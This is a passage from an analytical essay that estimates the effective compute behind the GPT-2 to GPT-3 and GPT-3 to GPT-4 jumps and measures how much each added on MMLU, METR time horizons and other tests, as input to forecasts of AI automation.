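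Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 entry "Speculative", a label that allows for a 31-fold error in either direction. But the grade applies to whichever is least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the narrower interval is probably a better guide to GPT-4's compute. The estimate also suits this argument because it doesn't depend on GPT-4's benchmark scores. Epoch AI infers some other models' compute from their scores, and those figures would be useless for working out how much ability a given amount of compute produces.

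GPT-4 used an estimated 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The interval is 26 to 140 times, or 1.4 to 2.1 OOMs. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, compute rose about 5,500-fold.

The two jumps multiplied compute by similar amounts, but OpenAI probably used the extra compute differently. *Compute-intensive models* also repeats an unconfirmed report that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens. If that is right, the rule of 6 implies that GPT-4 used about 270 billion parameters for each token, only one and a half times as many as GPT-3. (It may have had many more in total, since some networks use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.) So OpenAI made the first jump with a much larger network, and may have made the second mostly by training on 43 times as much text. A forecaster who treats the two jumps as examples of the same change is assuming that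 it doesn't matter whether extra compute goes to a larger network or to more text.

### The Chinchilla correction

It does matter to some extent, and the Chinchilla scaling law gives a way to work out how much. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

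$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that remains no matter how large the model is or how much text it is trained on, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can reduce one of these terms only by increasing the other, so there is a best split between parameters and tokens. DeepMind's researchers concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so a developer with four times the compute should double both.

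Neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3 was near this ratio. GPT-3 was too large for its training text, with 1.7 tokens per parameter, because OpenAI had followed an earlier scaling law that favoured large networks and comparatively little text. GPT-2 had about 280 tokens per parameter, on the 42-pass estimate, which made it too small for its text.

In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published plot and found that the constants in the formula fitted it poorly. Their own fit was:

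$$L(N, D) = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the second term (model size) is 0.059 and the third (data) is 0.132, so the loss is about 2.009. More than two thirds of the avoidable loss came from training on too little data. Training a model with 41 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens would reach the same loss with the least compute, because the two terms would be nearly equal, at 0.098 and 0.093. By the rule of 6, that would take 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-3 used 1.6 times as much.

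Forecasters often quote a larger saving. *Situational Awareness* puts it at threefold or more. DeepMind's original constants give a threefold saving (about 0.5 OOMs), with a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. The refitted constants give about half as many OOMs.

The correction also affects the first jump, but not in the way Davidson assumed when he lowered J from 2.5 to 2. Developers who knew the Chinchilla law would have used less compute to train GPT-2 as well as GPT-3, and J depends on the ratio between the two reduced totals. How much less GPT-2 would have needed depends on how much a model learns from repeated text. *Situational Awareness* cites research finding that repetition adds almost nothing after 16 passes. The table gives the ratio under two assumptions: that all 42 passes taught GPT-2 as much as new text would have, and that only the first 16 did.

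| | DeepMind's constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Least compute for GPT-3's loss | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Saving on GPT-3 | 3.0-fold | 1.6-fold |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 at the best split, all 42 passes counting | 34-fold | 90-fold |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 at the best split, 16 passes counting | 77-fold | 170-fold |

The actual increase was 83-fold. The correction shrinks the jump if we use DeepMind's constants, as Davidson expected, though only slightly if GPT-2 learned little from repeated data. With the better-fitting constants, the correction leaves the jump about the same or makes it larger, up to 2.2 orders of magnitude. These estimates are imprecise because the formula describes models trained on DeepMind's text, which differed from OpenAI's.

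The compute GPT-3 could have saved with a better balance of parameters and training tokens counts toward the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-4 when the Chinchilla result was available or nearly so, and according to unconfirmed figures GPT-4 had about 48 tokens per parameter, much closer to the optimal ratio than GPT-3. The better balance alone therefore added roughly 0.2 OOMs of effective compute to this jump.

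### Other progress in pretraining

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly algorithms had improved. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year. Their 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold.

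GPT-3 came out 15 months after GPT-2, so this trend implies a gain of almost fourfold, close to the threefold gain that Davidson assumed. Yet Brown and colleagues write that they used the same model and architecture as GPT-2, apart from a change that limits some layers to part of the preceding text. They did improve the data by training a classifier to pick out web pages resembling the text used for GPT-2, removing near-duplicate documents, and training the model more often on the better sources. Those steps probably helped, but nobody has measured how much they helped GPT-3, and Aschenbrenner treats the first jump as basically a simple scale-up. A threefold gain therefore looks like the upper end of the plausible range.

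More time passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4 than between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the algorithms changed more. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, about two years after GPT-3 came out. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months, the algorithmic gain over that period was eightfold, or 0.9 OOMs. Situational Awareness cites a comparison in which simple published changes to a GPT-3-style network helped as much as a sixfold increase in compute, at least for small models. Situational Awareness estimates the algorithmic gain for both jumps together at 1 to 2 OOMs.

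Aschenbrenner also offers a rougher argument from prices. OpenAI charged about the same for GPT-4 at launch as it had for GPT-3. Under the Chinchilla law, parameters grow with the square root of effective compute, and the cost of running a model grows roughly with its parameters. If the price stayed flat, better algorithms must have cancelled that growth and so supplied half of the OOMs of effective compute. With 1.8 OOMs of extra physical compute, effective compute would then have grown by 3.6 OOMs in total. Aschenbrenner rightly calls this argument naive, since chips became cheaper between 2020 and 2023 and prices also include profit.

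Averaging over a decade causes another problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, starts from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By removing individual innovations from small models, the researchers could account for less than a tenfold gain. They judged that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers, the design behind the GPT models. The advantage of transformers grows with compute, from small in small models to very large in frontier ones.

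The switch to transformers explains most of the decade's progress, but it happened before the first jump, since GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are all transformers. The gains Gundlach and colleagues found or estimated at small scale total less than 100-fold over 11 years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. If that was the true rate between GPT-3 and GPT-4, two years of progress added 0.35 OOMs rather than 0.9.

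A reviewer of Davidson's report, whose comments appear in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, had raised the same difficulty. The reviewer thought it would be more accurate to raise physical compute to the power of software than to multiply the two, since a better algorithm can change how steeply loss falls as compute grows. The reviewer's example comes from research on models of speech. There, avoidable loss fell with compute to the power 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, and the two curves crossed at 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Calling that crossing point C₀, an LSTM matches a transformer when

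$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_0} = \left(\frac{C_{\text{transformer}}}{C_0}\right)^{1.18}$$

If the same formula held for text, a transformer would match an LSTM trained with about 3.5 times as much compute at GPT-2's scale, 8 times as much at GPT-3's and 17 times as much at GPT-4's. Measured in LSTM operations, the first jump would be 180-fold instead of 83-fold, and J would be 2.3 instead of 1.9, even though the models would be the same. Davidson avoids this problem with transformers because he measures in 2020-FLOP, and developers already had transformers in 2020. The same problem would arise with a new design that had a steeper curve. The reviewer calculated that between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP, a fixed multiplier would understate one such improvement by a factor of about 150, and three of them by a factor of several million.

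There is some evidence that training efficiency has improved slowly at GPT-2's scale. Karpathy reported in January 2026 that he could beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after three hours of training on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Willison records that this cost about $73, or 600 times less than the original. Much of the fall in cost came from cheaper and faster chips. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the run took about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is between 27 and 110 times less compute than GPT-2 took, depending on whether OpenAI trained it on 32 chips or 32 boards. Over seven years, this is a gain of 1.6 to 2 times a year, whereas a threefold annual gain would have reduced the compute about 2,000-fold.

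The answer also depends on the measure. Thomas trained models like the smallest GPT-2 on 3.2 billion tokens, about 130 times fewer than OpenAI probably used. One of them predicted held-back web text better than OpenAI's model did, with a loss of 3.42 against 3.50. Judged by loss, training appears to have become more than 130 times as efficient. But when Thomas trained both models further to follow instructions, OpenAI's scored about 26 and the new one about 18. Doubling the amount of pretraining text lowered the loss to 3.32 but raised the score only to about 19. The mismatch may be partly because the held-back web text resembled what Thomas's models had trained on. Most published estimates of algorithmic progress, including those of Ho and colleagues, are based on how well models predict text, while Davidson's gap concerns the work they can do.

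### Learning from human feedback

GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 were only pretrained, while the public version of GPT-4 was also trained on human feedback. Comparisons of GPT-3 with GPT-4 therefore usually include a change that has little to do with the size of the training run.

OpenAI had tested this kind of training on GPT-3 in its InstructGPT experiment, published in 2022. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would like. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

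People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the ordinary 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. According to Brown and colleagues, pretraining a GPT-3-style model with 1.3 billion parameters took 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 132 times less than the full GPT-3. By this measure, human feedback was worth at least 2.1 OOMs of pretraining compute. OpenAI reported that the extra training for the 175-billion-parameter version took under 2% of the compute used for pretraining.

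This result doesn't justify adding 2.1 OOMs to GPT-4's effective compute. The contractors were rating how well each model did what the user asked, which is what the training targeted, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model still contains far less knowledge than one with 175 billion. Human feedback was worth over 2 OOMs in those ratings of helpfulness but made almost no difference to exam scores. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives average scores of 73.7% for the pretrained model and 74.0% for the finished one on the same set of exams.

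*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 paper by Davidson and three co-authors, tried to put many such techniques on one scale. Aschenbrenner's range of 5-fold to 30-fold comes from this survey. Its measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to improve a model's score as much as the technique does. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and 55% with a calculator. If a similar model without the calculator needs eight times the training compute to score 55%, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain on that test is eight.

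The paper covers tools, better prompts, programs that split a task into steps, methods for choosing among several answers, and training on improved data. Most of these techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Any further training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. The paper combines published results and includes no new experiments. Most of those results came from tests that each technique's inventors chose, so the gains on an ordinary task may well be smaller.

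Two techniques that each give a fivefold gain may not give a 25-fold gain together, since both may correct the same mistakes. Some techniques also depend on scale. When Google researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, they found that it helped models with around 100 billion parameters but did little for much smaller ones. It would have been almost useless for GPT-2. So part of the gain from post-training is a gain from scale that appeared only once someone found the right method, and it can't be divided cleanly between the two.

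Davidson's reviewer went further and doubted that compute-equivalents could describe such methods at all. The reviewer thought chain-of-thought was a qualitative advance, like the difference between answering on instinct and thinking a problem through. If so, there may be tasks that GPT-3 could not have done without chain-of-thought, however much extra pretraining it received, and for those tasks the compute-equivalent would be infinite.

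Even a modest allowance for post-training changes what the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 implies about scale. If physical compute contributed 1.8 OOMs (a 67-fold increase), better pretraining 0.9 and post-training 0.7 (a fivefold gain), effective compute grew by 3.4 OOMs. If improvement is proportional to OOMs of effective compute, physical compute accounts for only about half of the improvement from the original GPT-3 to the finished GPT-4. Another 67-fold increase with unchanged methods would then deliver about half a jump, although someone who credited the whole improvement to physical compute would expect a full one. Getting the whole improvement from physical compute alone would take about 2,500 times as much compute.

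The cleanest comparison would be between GPT-3 and GPT-4 after pretraining alone, but OpenAI never released the pretrained GPT-4 to the general public. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, removes some of the difference in later training, since both were trained with human feedback, but it covers only part of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### Low, middle and high estimates

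For the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the low figure assumes that OpenAI made 100 passes through GPT-2's training text, and the middle figure assumes 42. The high figure assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 single chips. The allowance for better pretraining ranges from none to Davidson's threefold gain, with a middle value based on the refitted Chinchilla formula. The figures include no allowance for post-training because neither model had any.

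For the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the raw compute figures are Epoch AI's estimate and its 90% interval. For pretraining, the low figure includes only the refitted Chinchilla saving, the middle figure is two years of Ho and colleagues' trend, and the high figure is Aschenbrenner's upper figure of two orders of magnitude, all assigned to this jump. For post-training, the low figure is no gain, as on the exams, the middle is fivefold, and the high is thirtyfold. The low and high totals assume that every component falls at the same end of its range, so the true values are very likely closer to the middle.

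The jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 look almost equal in raw compute. The second jump is probably larger by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) if we count improvements in pretraining, and by more than a full OOM if we also count post-training.

| OOMs | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 to GPT-3** | | | |
| Raw compute | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Better pretraining | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
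| Effective compute | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| **GPT-3 to GPT-4** | | | |
| Raw compute | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Better pretraining | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Effective compute, pretraining only | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Post-training | 0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Effective compute, with post-training | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5.6 |

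## What each jump added on tests of ability

On the middle estimates, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about 2 OOMs of effective compute and the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 about 3.4. Counting jumps also requires knowing how much ability each one added. Test scores show large gains and should be a better guide than impressions, but they don't establish how far each jump went towards expert performance. The answer ranges from less than a thousandth of the way to about two thirds, depending on the test and the scale used to express the result.

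### Scores on shared tests

LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage from a novel. Its designers picked passages whose last word people can guess after reading all of it but not from the final sentence alone. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 got 63% right, against more than 95% for people. GPT-3 got 76% with no examples in its prompt and 86% with some, according to Brown and colleagues. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 has no LAMBADA score, and by then there was little room for improvement on the test.

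MMLU is one of the few tests with published scores for all three models. The test, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 43.9%. OpenAI later reported 86.4% for GPT-4.

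GPT-2's score is inflated relative to GPT-3's because Hendrycks and colleagues first trained GPT-2 further on other question-answering datasets and on MMLU's own practice questions, whereas GPT-3 got only five worked examples in its prompt. Such training makes a large difference on this test. UnifiedQA, a model other researchers had trained on question answering, scored 48.9% with 11 billion parameters, better than GPT-3 with 175 billion. Even its smallest version, with 60 million parameters, scored 29.3%, while versions of GPT-3 with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, prompted without extra training, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%. GPT-2 was smaller than any of these GPT-3 versions and would very probably have scored about 25% under the same conditions. GPT-4's score is easier to compare with GPT-3's, since OpenAI also tested the pretrained model with five examples.

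The table adds other tests that GPT-3 and GPT-4 both took. The number of examples in the prompt varied somewhat between the two models.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | last word of a passage | 63% | 86% | none published |
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 32% (after extra training) | 44% | 86% |
| HellaSwag | common sense about everyday events | – | 79% | 95% |
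| ARC (challenge set) | grade-school science | – | 52% | 96% |
| WinoGrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | – | 78% | 88% |
| DROP | reading comprehension with arithmetic | – | 37 | 81 |
| HumanEval | short Python programs | – | 0% | 67% |

The same jump in compute added 10 points on WinoGrande and 67 on HumanEval. WinoGrande had less room for improvement, since guessing scores 50% and GPT-3 already scored 78%. When OpenAI researchers introduced HumanEval in 2021, they reported that GPT-3 solved none of the problems, while a 12-billion-parameter model trained on public code solved 29%. Much of the gain on HumanEval therefore came from the choice of training data.

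OpenAI compared GPT-4's exam results with those of GPT-3.5, so the exams cover only part of the jump from GPT-3. The gains were uneven. Scores rose from about the 40th percentile to the 88th on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and from the 25th to the 80th on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination. They stayed at the 54th percentile on the writing part of that examination and fell from 36 to 30 out of 150 on one mathematics competition for school pupils.

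The most quoted result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400 and GPT-4 scored 298. OpenAI converted these to roughly the 10th and 90th percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the 90th percentile to people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed the previous July, and repeat candidates score well below the general run of candidates. Against a July group, Tech Brew (2024) reported, the same paper puts GPT-4 at about the 69th percentile. Against people taking the exam for the first time, Martínez estimated the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject this conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

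Martínez also checked the score of 298. The multiple-choice result held up in a repeat of the test, but problems in the marking of the essays cast doubt on that part of the total. If the score is correct, it is high enough to pass in every state that uses the exam. An 85-point improvement on a 400-point test became an 80-point rise in percentile because most candidates score in a narrow band, and GPT-4 scored higher than nearly all of them. Compared with first-time candidates only, the rise is about 50 to 60 percentile points. A rise in percentile depends as much on how closely the candidates' scores are bunched as on how much the model improved.

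### How much of the MMLU range each jump crossed

To turn scores into a count of jumps, a forecaster needs a bottom and a top for the range. For MMLU, the natural bottom is 25%, the score from guessing. The top can be expert performance, which Hendrycks and colleagues estimated at 89.8%. They used the 95th-percentile score where an exam board had published one and made an educated guess elsewhere.

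Expertise is 64.8 points above guessing. GPT-2 scored 7.4 points above guessing. The jump to GPT-3 added 11.5 points, or 18% of the range, and the jump to GPT-4 added 42.5 points, or 66%. GPT-4 was then 3.4 points below expertise, about 5% of the range. If GPT-2 would have scored 25% without its extra training, the jump to GPT-3 covered 29% of the range.

The choice of endpoint matters more than that correction. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested people recruited online who had no special training, and they scored 34.5%. If the range ends at that score, GPT-2 had already covered more than three quarters of it, and GPT-3 scored well above the endpoint.

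Percentages have another drawback, which is that ten points aren't always the same achievement. A model that goes from 50% to 60% has cut its errors by a fifth, while one that goes from 89% to 99% has cut them by ten elevenths. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, where p is the proportion of correct answers:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds of a correct answer by equal factors. GPT-2 gave about 0.48 correct answers for each wrong one, GPT-3 gave 0.78 and GPT-4 gave 6.4, so the odds rose 1.6-fold and then 8.1-fold. The jump to GPT-3 covered 15% of the range between 25% and 89.8% accuracy on this scale, and the jump to GPT-4 covered 64%, so changing the scale makes little difference here.

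The results change a lot if full automation requires near-perfect answers. With 99% as the endpoint, the jump to GPT-3 covered 9% of the range in log-odds and the jump to GPT-4 covered 37%, which leaves 48%, compared with 17% in ordinary percentage points. With 100% as the endpoint, the log-odds are infinite, so no finite improvement covers any share of the range.

Lucky guesses cause a similar problem at the bottom of the scale. If each model knew some answers and guessed the rest, GPT-2 knew about 10% of the answers, GPT-3 25% and GPT-4 82%. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was then 2.3 times as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in log-odds of knowing an answer, compared with 4.3 times in log-odds of a correct answer and 3.7 times in percentage points. The jump to GPT-4 was larger on all three measures, but the ratio depends on which measure is used, and that choice is a matter of convention.

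### Time horizons

All of these scales stop at a perfect score on a fixed set of questions. METR tried to avoid this by measuring the length of the tasks a model can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, took seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia took about a minute, fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and some programming projects took eight hours or more.

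The researchers then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here t is how long the task took people, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the model succeeds half the time.

*AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data, gives time horizons of 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 and 8.9 seconds for GPT-3. METR first estimated GPT-4's horizon at 5.4 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test set to 228 tasks and lowered that estimate to 3.5 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.9. It did not re-estimate GPT-2 or GPT-3, because the testing software would have needed large changes to work with them. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. *On the estimation and validity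 of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, the figure used below.

Task length rose from 2.4 seconds to 8.9 seconds between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which is 1.9 doublings, and to 4 minutes with GPT-4, which is another 4.8. Kwa and colleagues treat a task of one working month, or 167 hours, as a milestone for AI that could produce large economic value without supervision. Getting from 4 minutes to 167 hours takes 11.3 more doublings. The jump to GPT-3 therefore covered 11% of the doublings between GPT-2 and a month, and the jump to GPT-4 covered 27%, leaving 63%.

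| Scale | Range | Below GPT-2 | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Beyond GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, percentage points | 25% to 89.8% | 11% | 18% | 66% | 5% |
| MMLU, log-odds | 25% to 89.8% | 11% | 15% | 64% | 10% |
| MMLU, log-odds | 25% to 99% | 6% | 9% | 37% | 48% |
| Time horizon, doublings | 2.4 seconds to 167 hours | 0% | 11% | 27% | 63% |
| Time horizon, hours | 2.4 seconds to 167 hours | 0% | 0.001% | 0.04% | 99.96% |

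Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the number of further jumps, each as large as the one to GPT-4, needed to reach the end of the range. The result is less than a tenth of a jump on MMLU in percentage points, 1.3 jumps in log-odds with 99% as the endpoint, 2.4 jumps in doublings, and about 2,600 jumps in plain hours. Few people would defend the last figure, because it treats the step from one minute to two as the same size as the step from 100 hours to 100 hours and one minute. The other three measures are all reasonable ways to read the evidence, but the largest of their results is about 30 times the smallest.

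The table converts doublings into compute, using the middle estimates from the previous section and assuming that each doubling still requires the same number of OOMs. Effective compute here includes post-training because METR tested the finished version of GPT-4.

| Rate taken from | Doublings | Effective compute, OOMs | OOMs for 11.3 more doublings | The same in physical compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
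| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| Both | 6.6 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 6.3 |

The figures for physical compute are lower because they are based on the assumption that developers keep improving algorithms and post-training as fast as before while raw FLOP grows.

These totals start at GPT-4, so they can't be compared directly with Davidson's 4 OOMs, which start at AI able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks. But they bear on Aschenbrenner's argument that one more improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 might be enough for AI to do basically any remote job. GPT-4's horizon is 100 times GPT-2's, and another hundredfold increase brings it to just under seven hours. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that by March 2026, yet the model could not do every remote job. Either a second improvement of that size was not enough,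 or doublings of the horizon are the wrong way to measure the improvement.

There are also reasons to doubt the measurements. METR could estimate horizons for GPT-2 and GPT-3 only because it wrote 66 very short tasks, most of which involve choosing between options or filling in a word. GPT-3 scored zero on all the longer tasks, and METR assigned GPT-2 zeros on them without running it. The curve doesn't account for guessing, even though a guess is right a quarter of the time on some of the short tasks. The original GPT-3 was no longer available, so METR ran a later model that OpenAI advertised as equivalent.

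METR also times people differently on very short tasks than on longer ones. On the very short tasks, it counts only the time spent reading the question and choosing an answer. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. If half of a four-minute task is such overhead, GPT-4's horizon is closer to two minutes by the standard METR applied to GPT-3, and the 4.8 doublings fall to 3.8.

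Nguyen and Fithian found a further problem when they compared how long each task took people with how hard it was for the models. They estimated a task's difficulty based on which models succeeded at it. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon lies in the range where difficulty hardly rises, so a slight change in its ability or in the choice of tasks could change the estimate a lot.

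One crude correction is to count the stretch from 2 to 30 minutes as no progress. This shrinks the jump to GPT-4 from 4.8 doublings to 3.8, and the remaining distance from 11.3 to 8.4. At the rate of the jump to GPT-4, covering that distance takes 7.6 OOMs of effective compute instead of 8.1, so the total is less sensitive to the problem than GPT-4's own horizon is. Ordinary sampling error changes the total more, since the same calculation gives 6.4 to 12.5 OOMs across METR's January interval for GPT-4.

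### Why a month-long horizon is not full automation

A model with a one-month horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter, so reaching a one-month horizon at 80% reliability takes about 2.3 more doublings of the horizon. At the rate of the jump to GPT-4, those doublings would take another 1.7 OOMs of compute. Many employers would want reliability above 80%.

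The tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that a single model's horizons on all economically valuable tasks will range over several orders of magnitude. A range of just two orders of magnitude would equal the whole gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A model could then handle software tasks that take people a month, but only tasks of less than two hours in some other field, and full automation has to include its worst field. Time horizons may not apply to some work at all. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes from its main analysis any group of tasks where the time people need is only weakly related to whether models succeed.

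METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. A program checks the answer, nobody else is involved, the situation rarely changes while the model works, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Models did worse on the messier tasks in the set. The people METR timed also knew little about the project in advance, so they took longer than an employee would. On a handful of real tasks from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Work that takes a contractor a month might take an insider two days to a week.

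A month could also be too demanding a target. Davidson divides jobs into their smallest subtasks, and few of those take a month. If eight hours were enough, GPT-4 would be only 6.9 doublings short of the target, or 4.9 OOMs at the rate of the jump to GPT-4. Each tenfold change in the target changes the total by 2.4 OOMs. Nobody has shown which task length corresponds to full automation. Kwa and colleagues point out that AI able to do every task an expert can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. Reaching that would take infinitely many doublings, so the trend would have to become faster than exponential before such a system arrived.

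### Sudden and gradual gains

Everything so far assumes that ability rises by some regular amount as compute grows. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) describe cases where it apparently doesn't in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they argue that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. MMLU looks like a good example. Going from 2.7 billion parameters to 13 billion didn't raise GPT-3's score, but going to 175 billion added 18 points. Someone extrapolating from the three smaller versions would have predicted a score of 25% for the largest.

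In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many such leaps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets no credit unless every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. Take three models that get 60%, 80% and 95% of tokens right:

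| | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 60% | 0.6% |
| Middle model | 80% | 11% |
| Largest model | 95% | 60% |

The step to the middle model adds 20 points when answers are scored by token, and the step to the largest model adds 15. When the same models are scored by whole answers, the second step is about five times as large as the first.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real results. When they rescored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, instead of by whether the whole answer was right, the sudden gains became gradual. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option above all the others. MMLU also uses the second rule. A model's confidence in the right answer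 can keep rising without changing its score, as long as the model rates some wrong option slightly higher.

OpenAI's own forecasts for GPT-4 support this view, up to a point. Before training finished, the company predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which approached zero along a smooth curve as compute grew. If each hundredfold increase in compute halved the logarithm's distance to zero, a pass rate of 1% would rise to 10%, then 32%, then 56%. The gains would be 9, 22 and 24 points, even though the underlying rule stayed the same. The method works only for problems that even the small models solve occasionally, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, where earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, GPT-4 reversed the trend. Some jumps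 also remain abrupt even under gradual scoring, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

The dispute matters for the share of the range crossed even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every case. An all-or-nothing score tends to stay low, climb steeply and then level off near the top, so whichever jump falls on the steep part looks very large. For example, OpenAI's results on programming puzzles from the website LeetCode show that from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the share solved rose by 46 points on the easy puzzles, 16 on the medium ones and 7 on the hard ones. A forecaster would conclude that most of the work was done or that it had barely begun, depending on whether they had only the easy puzzles or only the hard ones.

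Across the three generations, scores on different tests rose at different times. GPT-2 had already solved more than half of LAMBADA, MMLU scores rose fastest between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and METR's hour-long tasks came within reach only after GPT-4. Today's models score so close to the maximum on LAMBADA, MMLU, HumanEval and the professional exams that these tests can no longer tell them apart, and METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable horizons above 16 hours. So the jump to GPT-4 covered two thirds of MMLU partly because of when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the questions and how hard they made them.

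For forecasting automation, though, an all-or-nothing score may be closer than a gradual one to what Davidson wants to measure, provided the test resembles the job. A firm that needs a correct invoice gains nothing from one with nine digits right out of ten, so a model's usefulness may rise suddenly even while its ability rises smoothly. But it is hard to tell from a low all-or-nothing score how much more compute the job needs, because a model just short of the steep part of the curve and a model several OOMs below it can both score close to zero.

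## What each jump added in paid work

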